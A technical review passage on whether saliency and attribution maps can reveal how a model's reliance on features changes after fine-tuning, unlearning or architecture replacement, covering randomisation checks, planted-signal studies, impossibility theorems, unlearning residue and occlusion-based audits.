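The Efficient test is based on the idea that a random model should have a more disordered map, with disorder measured from a histogram of the map's scores. Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this test, reversing the order from the original test. The histogram ignores where each score lies, so if retraining moved a map's highlights from a face to a coat without changing the distribution of scores, the result would be zero. This makes the test unsuitable for comparing models before and after an update.

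The researchers compared the tests by scoring, from 0 to 1, how consistently each behaved under small and large disturbances. At least one of the two new tests scored higher than the original in all 16 settings, but no test scored above 0.74, and many differences were within the margin of error. Every attribution method's output changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version of the check.

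In recent studies, the result still depends heavily on what researchers measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a classifier's built-in maps before and after full randomisation. The top 10% of regions overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give, although a cosine similarity of 0.963 suggested little change. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, (10, 9) and (9, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but rank the features in opposite orders.

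*LAYER* (2025), a study of back pain, counts a fall in average saliency after randomisation as a pass. This is weak evidence, because Cheng and colleagues found that untrained networks can have tiny gradients. A method could pass even if the pattern of its maps never changed.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines a weather-forecasting model, uses better controls. It compares the trained model's maps with those of models randomised with five seeds, the random models' maps with one another, and every map with the input. If the random models' maps are as similar to one another as to the trained model's, the similarity does not come from learned weights. If all the maps resemble the input, the input is the likely source. Integrated Gradients gave stable results across 100 forecasts, and gradient times input also did well.

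### From random weights to a small update

Sarpong and Commey call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. For before-and-after comparisons, one reason is that replacing every weight is far more drastic than most updates. A method that reports only the feature with the largest gradient would register a change in gradients from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and random weights would often change its output too. But it would miss an update from (3, 1) to (3, 2.9), which nearly triples the model's response to the second feature.

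A failed check is more informative, because it means an unchanged map is not evidence that the model is unchanged. In unlearning, a method that fails could make a successful removal look incomplete, since the map would still highlight the forgotten face. In an audit of a routine update, it could hide a new shortcut.

Randomisation can also help interpret a particular similarity score. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, reports these average Spearman correlations with the trained model's maps for 40 images:

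| Layers randomised, from the top | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The above and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because its maps mostly reflect low-level image structure, regardless of what the classifier learned. The third row suggests a narrower conclusion, that the maps depend little on how the final layers use learned features. The maps do depend on the features themselves, since the correlation fell sharply once the middle blocks were random.

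Suppose a developer fine-tuned only the classifier and last block of this network, and the old and new SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of 0.8. The auditor could not treat this as a sign of stability, because randomising the weights in those layers gives a correlation of 0.81. Randomising exactly the layers that an update changed shows how low the similarity can be expected to fall.

Auditors can also test whether the maps respond to smaller changes, for example by adding random noise to the weights in steps, up to the size of the actual update. A gradual response, like the one Bahumanya and colleagues found with more steps of Tent, is better evidence of sensitivity to small changes than passing a test with random weights. To show that the maps respond correctly, auditors also need models whose reliance on input features is already known.

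### When an update replaces the architecture

Some updates replace the network with one of a different design, and a saliency method may work on one design but not the other. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tested Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and their SmoothGrad versions on three networks that locate objects in images. The maps passed the weight and label checks on EfficientDet-D0, but on the older SSD they did not respond to random weights. On Faster R-CNN, large chequered patterns remained in the maps after randomisation.

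The August 2026 benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures with object outlines. It measured how often a map's brightest point falls inside a box around the object, which a random point does 61% of the time. It also measured the share of the map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline, which averages 0.18 for a random map. The table ranks Grad-CAM on the first measure among the 11 methods that work on every network. VarGrad, shown for comparison, uses the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the input.

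| Network | Grad-CAM: brightest point in box | Grad-CAM: rank | Grad-CAM: share in outline | VarGrad: share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | Joint 1st | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 1st | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | Joint 1st | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 5th | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 1st | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | Joint 1st | 0.55 | 0.55 |
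| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 10th | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 11th | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM ranks first or joint first on five networks and last on EfficientViT-B2, where its brightest point lands on the object less often than a random point would. The benchmark paper attributes this poor result to EfficientViT's linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every position of the final feature map. On 20 images, activation strength varied about half as much across positions in EfficientViT-B2 as in Swin-B. The networks also range in size from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not be the only cause.

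Suppose a company replaces ResNet-50 with EfficientViT-B2 and audits the change with Grad-CAM. The share of the map on the object falls from 0.58 to 0.27, which looks like a shift towards the background. With VarGrad, the share goes from 0.58 to 0.57, which looks like almost no change. At least one of these impressions must be misleading, but neither method can show which, because a classifier may in fact use the background.

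Choosing the method that performed best on the old network does not solve the problem, because the methods rank differently on different networks. The average correlation between the rankings on two networks was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. An auditor should therefore run the randomisation checks on both architectures and compare the networks with at least one method that does not depend on gradients or internal feature maps, such as occlusion. The brightest point of the occlusion map fell inside the box for 95% of images with ResNet-50 and 88% with EfficientViT-B2, but the method took 11 seconds per image, about 400 times as long as Grad-CAM.

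## Whether a changed map means changed reliance

A saliency method can pass the randomisation tests and still highlight features that the model does not rely on. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to know which features a model does rely on. They can plant a misleading signal in the training data, or alter an input and measure how the output changes.

### Models with a planted signal

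In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some models, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To measure reliance on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

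Comparing a normal and a spurious model on the same image is like comparing a model before and after an update that introduced a shortcut. The table gives average similarities (SSIM) for models trained with the hospital tag. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Hands: plain gradient | Hands: Integrated Gradients | Hands: Guided Backprop | Dogs: plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
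| Spurious model and ideal map, tagged images | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Normal model and ideal map, tagged images | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Spurious and normal models, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Spurious and normal models, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The first row shows that the maps can reveal a visible tag to someone who already suspects it. But the maps of normal models also highlight the tag, and for dogs, the normal model's plain gradient map matches the ideal map better than the spurious model's does. If retraining removed a model's reliance on the tag, the tag could remain just as bright in the new map, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the retraining had failed.

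Someone who does not suspect the tag may have only untagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that such a user could not tell from the maps that anything was wrong. This is debatable for the plain gradient, because 0.37 means weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But without a comparison between normal models, 0.37 could also be ordinary retraining variation. When the signal was a blurred background, no method reliably revealed it, even to someone looking for it.

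The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For spurious models, the median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. The maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models.

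Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that maps contain information that people and SSIM miss. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes, each from different initial weights. They then trained another classifier to distinguish the two groups using their Integrated Gradients maps, with 70 models of each kind for training and the remaining 60 for testing. Its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other, compared with 50% by chance.

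Retraining variation cannot explain this result, because the test models had new seeds. But the classifier learned from 70 examples of models with the same shortcut it had to detect, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not have such examples. On the second dataset, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images that contained no signal and belonged to classes unconnected with the signal. The maps therefore reflected how the model was trained, but they did not necessarily highlight the features the model relied on.

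### Where a model looks and how well it generalises

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested the related assumption that when a model fails on new data, its saliency maps highlight the wrong part of the image. The task was to tell whether a synthetic image contained one cross or two. In the training images, the answer was also indicated by which bottom corner contained a box. In the test images the corners were swapped, so a network that relied on the box would get every answer wrong, for an AUROC of 0.

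They compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask marking the relevant region:

- **Masked** trains on images in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal features for the shuffled and original images.
- **Adversarial** trains the network so that a second network cannot tell those two sets of features apart.
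- **GradMask** and **RRR** penalise input gradients outside the region.

The researchers scored each map by selecting as many of its brightest pixels as the region contains, then dividing the number of pixels in both the selection and the region by the number in at least one of them. On the synthetic images, the ordinary network scored an AUROC of about 0, and networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generally did better on the test. The Masked network was an exception, as it generalised well even though its maps still highlighted the box, which it had never seen in training.

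The X-ray experiments used the same approach. One task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two hospital collections. The other was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images showed the chest from one of two views. Each test set reversed the pattern. For the heart task, the relevant region was the whole image except its edges, and for pneumonia it was the area inside boxes drawn by experts. The table gives averages over ten seeds, using plain gradient maps.

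| Training method | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap fell slightly. GradMask penalises gradients outside the target region, so it unsurprisingly had the highest overlap, but its AUROC was no better than chance. Viviano and colleagues doubt the value of saliency maps for diagnosing whether a model has overfitted.

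The maps may still have been right about which regions the networks used. The view from which an X-ray is taken affects the whole image, including the lungs, so a network could stop using the view and still rely on the same regions. The researchers acknowledge that misleading cues can lie inside the mask. They also computed occlusion maps, which test reliance more directly, and for ActDiff on pneumonia these too showed no shift towards the boxes (overlap fell from 0.08 to 0.04). The weak step may be inferring what a network uses in a region from the region's location alone. Similarly, a map that highlights a face can't show whether the classifier responds to gender, expression or lighting.

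Ordinary training on balanced data is the closest parallel to the doctor and nurse example, and the maps there changed as expected. Overlap was 0.48 instead of 0.40 for the heart task and 0.17 instead of 0.10 for pneumonia, and AUROC was much higher in both. However, the balanced experiments used different test images, which could account for part of the change.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

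Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from a map about how a model responds when a feature changes. They treat this as a hypothesis test in which the user sees only the attributions for one input and must choose between two descriptions of the model near that input, for example that its output rises or falls as a feature increases.

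The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. For these methods, no decision rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing across all models in a sufficiently rich class, such as neural networks of moderate size. The theorems also require the baseline to lie outside the range of feature values in question, as a black image usually does.

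For example, suppose a model f has one feature, with input x = 1 and baseline 0. By completeness, that feature's Integrated Gradients score must equal f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Score at x = 1 | Behaviour near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | Rises with x |
| f(x) = min(2x, 1) | 1 | Flat |
| f(x) = max(x, 0.5) | 0.5 | Rises with x, exactly as in the first model |

The first two models have the same score but respond differently to x. The first and third respond identically when x is above 0.5 but have different scores, because their outputs differ at the baseline. An update that changed only a model's response to black images could therefore change its Integrated Gradients maps for ordinary photographs.

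Subtracting one map from the other does not avoid the problem. If two Integrated Gradients maps share a baseline, their difference is the Integrated Gradients map of the change in output, f_B − f_A. If both models are neural networks, a neural network can also compute f_B − f_A, so the same limits apply to its map.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorems do not cover them. The gradients in the table are 1, 0 and 1, which correctly describe each model near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that gradients are often more reliable than complete and linear methods for questions about very small changes to the input. But covering a face is a large change, and a gradient gives no guarantee about its effect.

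The theorems concern the worst case, so Integrated Gradients might still work for the models that training usually produces. But the researchers also report that it fails on average, both for randomly chosen polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets. They propose instead defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs.

### What remains inside a model after unlearning

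Habbati and colleagues found that an unlearned model can retain information that no longer appears in its output. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* applies similar tests to more unlearning methods. One test trains a new linear classifier on the network's final features, and the other measures how far each image's features are from the class averages. The table shows accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. SCRUB trains a model to produce different outputs from the original on the forget set and similar outputs elsewhere, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with training on the retained data.

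| Model | Its own output | New linear classifier | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 77% | 47% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92% | 80% |
| SalUn | 0% | 93% | 94% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 75% | 55% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67% | 52% |

The features of the random-label and SalUn models still separate the forgotten class almost as well as the original model's features do. But the reference reaches 77% even though it was never trained on the class, because features learned from cars and ships also help to recognise aeroplanes. On CIFAR-100, the reference scores higher than SalUn (85% versus 78%). On the linear test for CIFAR-10, the random-label and SalUn models score about 15 points above the reference, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ score no higher than the reference.

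In a larger study, *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 random classes from networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They compared the networks' internal features using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score. Every unlearned network had features more similar to the original's than to the retrained reference's, including those whose accuracy closely matched the reference's. Unlearning only the last layer gave similar features and accuracies to unlearning the whole network, which suggests that the methods mostly changed the last layer.

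Part of this similarity may come from shared starting weights, since the reference was trained from scratch. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) reduces this problem by fine-tuning both the original and the reference from the same pretrained image-and-text model. Of 170 unlearned models that still performed well on retained data, 78% were closer to the reference in accuracy than the original was, but 94% were farther from the reference in their internal activations.

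Greater distance from the reference does not necessarily mean that information remains, because any extra training can disturb the activations. A behavioural test from the same study is more convincing. Khan and colleagues took models trained with shuffled answer options and reordered the options of forgotten multiple-choice questions. The unlearned models answered 25% of these questions, and the reference answered 6%.

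### Why a map of the output can miss this information

A classifier's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the final features hₘ(x), so the gradient of the forgotten class's logit is

∂S/∂x = Σₘ wₘ × ∂hₘ/∂x

If unlearning sets these weights wₘ to zero, the map for that class goes blank, although every feature is unchanged and new weights would restore the class. This is close to what happens in practice. When *An Illusion of Unlearning?* restricted SalUn to the last layer, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes stayed at 93%.

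The same paper proves that, in an idealised network with fixed features, gradient ascent makes the forgotten class's weights point in the opposite direction. The new weights are −c times the old ones, where c is positive, and so are all the logit's derivatives. What an auditor sees then depends on the type of map:

- A normalised map of absolute values is identical to the original, so it looks as if nothing was removed.
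- A Grad-CAM map drops negative values, so the object disappears and regions that used to count against the class light up instead. It looks as if the model has forgotten the object and now attends to the background.

The features have not changed, so neither impression describes them. A change to the last layer alone could therefore move the highlight off a forgotten face.

One remedy is to train a new linear classifier on the features of each model (original, unlearned and reference) and map the gradient of its logit for the forgotten class, instead of the gradient of the model's own output. If the face stands out in the unlearned model's map but not in the reference model's, the unlearned model's features probably still contain information that the reference model's features lack. The accuracy of the new classifiers would still be the main evidence, and the maps would suggest where in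 the image the information comes from.

### Gradient maps of language models compared with random words

In language models, researchers can delete words and see whether the answer survives. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens (words or word fragments) with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's prediction remained:

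retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

If a model scores a film review 0.78 for "positive", empty text 0.50, and the kept words alone 0.72, retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%. Deleting most of a text damages it whichever words remain, so the researchers repeated the test with 50 random selections of the same number of words. The win rate is the percentage of these selections that the highlighted words beat, with 50% expected by chance.

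Gradient attributions had a win rate below 50% in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and task, compared with four for attention weights. Some of the 14 were within a point or two of chance, but others were far below it. For a review that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, the gradient for one model ranked the word "a" highest. The test may be somewhat unfair to gradients, because it checks whether a few words are enough to support the prediction, while gradients measure sensitivity to small changes. It is still relevant to an auditor who treats the top words as the basis for a decision, because that assumes those words are enough to support it.

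The result also depends on how the other words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing them with words from other texts instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this lowered the win rate of attention from 86% to 43%, while that of gradients stayed at about 83%. On the same task, the gradient win rate for GPT-2 ranged from 15% to 69% across three wordings of the prompt, with no change to the model.

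Basu and Chakraborty report that, on sentiment tasks, attributions are more faithful in instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, than in base models. The table shows the average of their gradient win rates under deletion for the three base models and for the four tuned ones, counting a chat model as tuned.

| Task | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, short film reviews | 48% | 46% |
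| Sentiment, long film reviews | 48% | 77% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 57% | 61% |
| News topics | 47% | 50% |

With gradients, the gap between base and tuned models is clear only on the long reviews. The highest win rate of all, 97%, came from a base model on the sentence task. None of the base models is paired with a tuned version of itself, so differences in size, architecture or original training data could also explain the gap. Testing the effect of tuning would require comparing the same model before and after tuning, with the same prompts.

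If tuning does change how faithful the maps are, a difference between two maps could reflect a change in what the model relies on or a change in the map's faithfulness. Suppose a base model and its tuned version both rely on "gorgeous", but the base model's map highlights "a" and the tuned model's map highlights "gorgeous". The comparison would suggest that the model began using the adjective after tuning, when only the map's faithfulness had changed. Agreement with human judgement can't separate the two causes. On the sentence task, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between a map's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as important.

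### Removing the feature from both models

A researcher can separate these causes by measuring reliance in both models without using the maps. One way is occlusion, which Hemmat and Fatemi used in Delta-Audit. It measures how far each model's output falls when a feature is removed or replaced. Subtracting the old model's fall from the new model's gives the change in reliance, which the researcher can compare with the change in the feature's saliency on the same inputs.

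The invented numbers in the table show how this might work for the doctor and nurse classifiers. The effect is how much the probability of "nurse" falls when the face is covered.

| Share of map on the face | Effect of covering the face | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 10% | 0.30 → 0.05 | Reliance fell, and the map reflected it |
| 40% → 10% | 0.30 → 0.30 | The map changed but reliance did not |
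| 40% → 40% | 0.30 → 0.05 | Reliance fell, and the map missed it |

A single image could fit any of these rows by chance. Over many images, the researcher can check whether the change in the map correlates with the change in reliance, and whether the first predicts the second better for the face than for other regions.

As with saliency maps, both models should be scored for the same class. Using the difference between the "nurse" and "doctor" logits as the score avoids saturation. Dividing a patch's effect on each model's score by the average effect of random patches of the same size on that model corrects for the scale of the logits. It also helps when one model reacts more strongly to any grey patch, which is likely if neither model saw such patches in training.

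The replacement should change as little as possible besides the feature named in the claim. Covering a face removes gender, expression and skin tone together, so it can test reliance on the face but not on gender. Replacing a man's face with a woman's, while keeping the pose and lighting similar, comes closer to testing reliance on gender. Adding a feature can isolate its effect better than removing one, as when Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto untagged X-rays. If two kinds of replacement lead to different results, as they did in some of Basu and Chakraborty's tests, the researcher should report both.

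Removing one feature at a time can also understate reliance. If a model computes max(x₁, x₂) and both features equal 1, setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a similar effect among the internal components of small transformers that sorted numbers. Removing certain components with large weight gradients one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Redundant input features pose the same problem. For the doctor and nurse classifiers, the researcher should cover the face, the coat and then both, in each model. If covering the face alone has little effect on the new classifier but covering both has a much larger effect than covering the coat alone, the classifier can still use the face when the coat is hidden.
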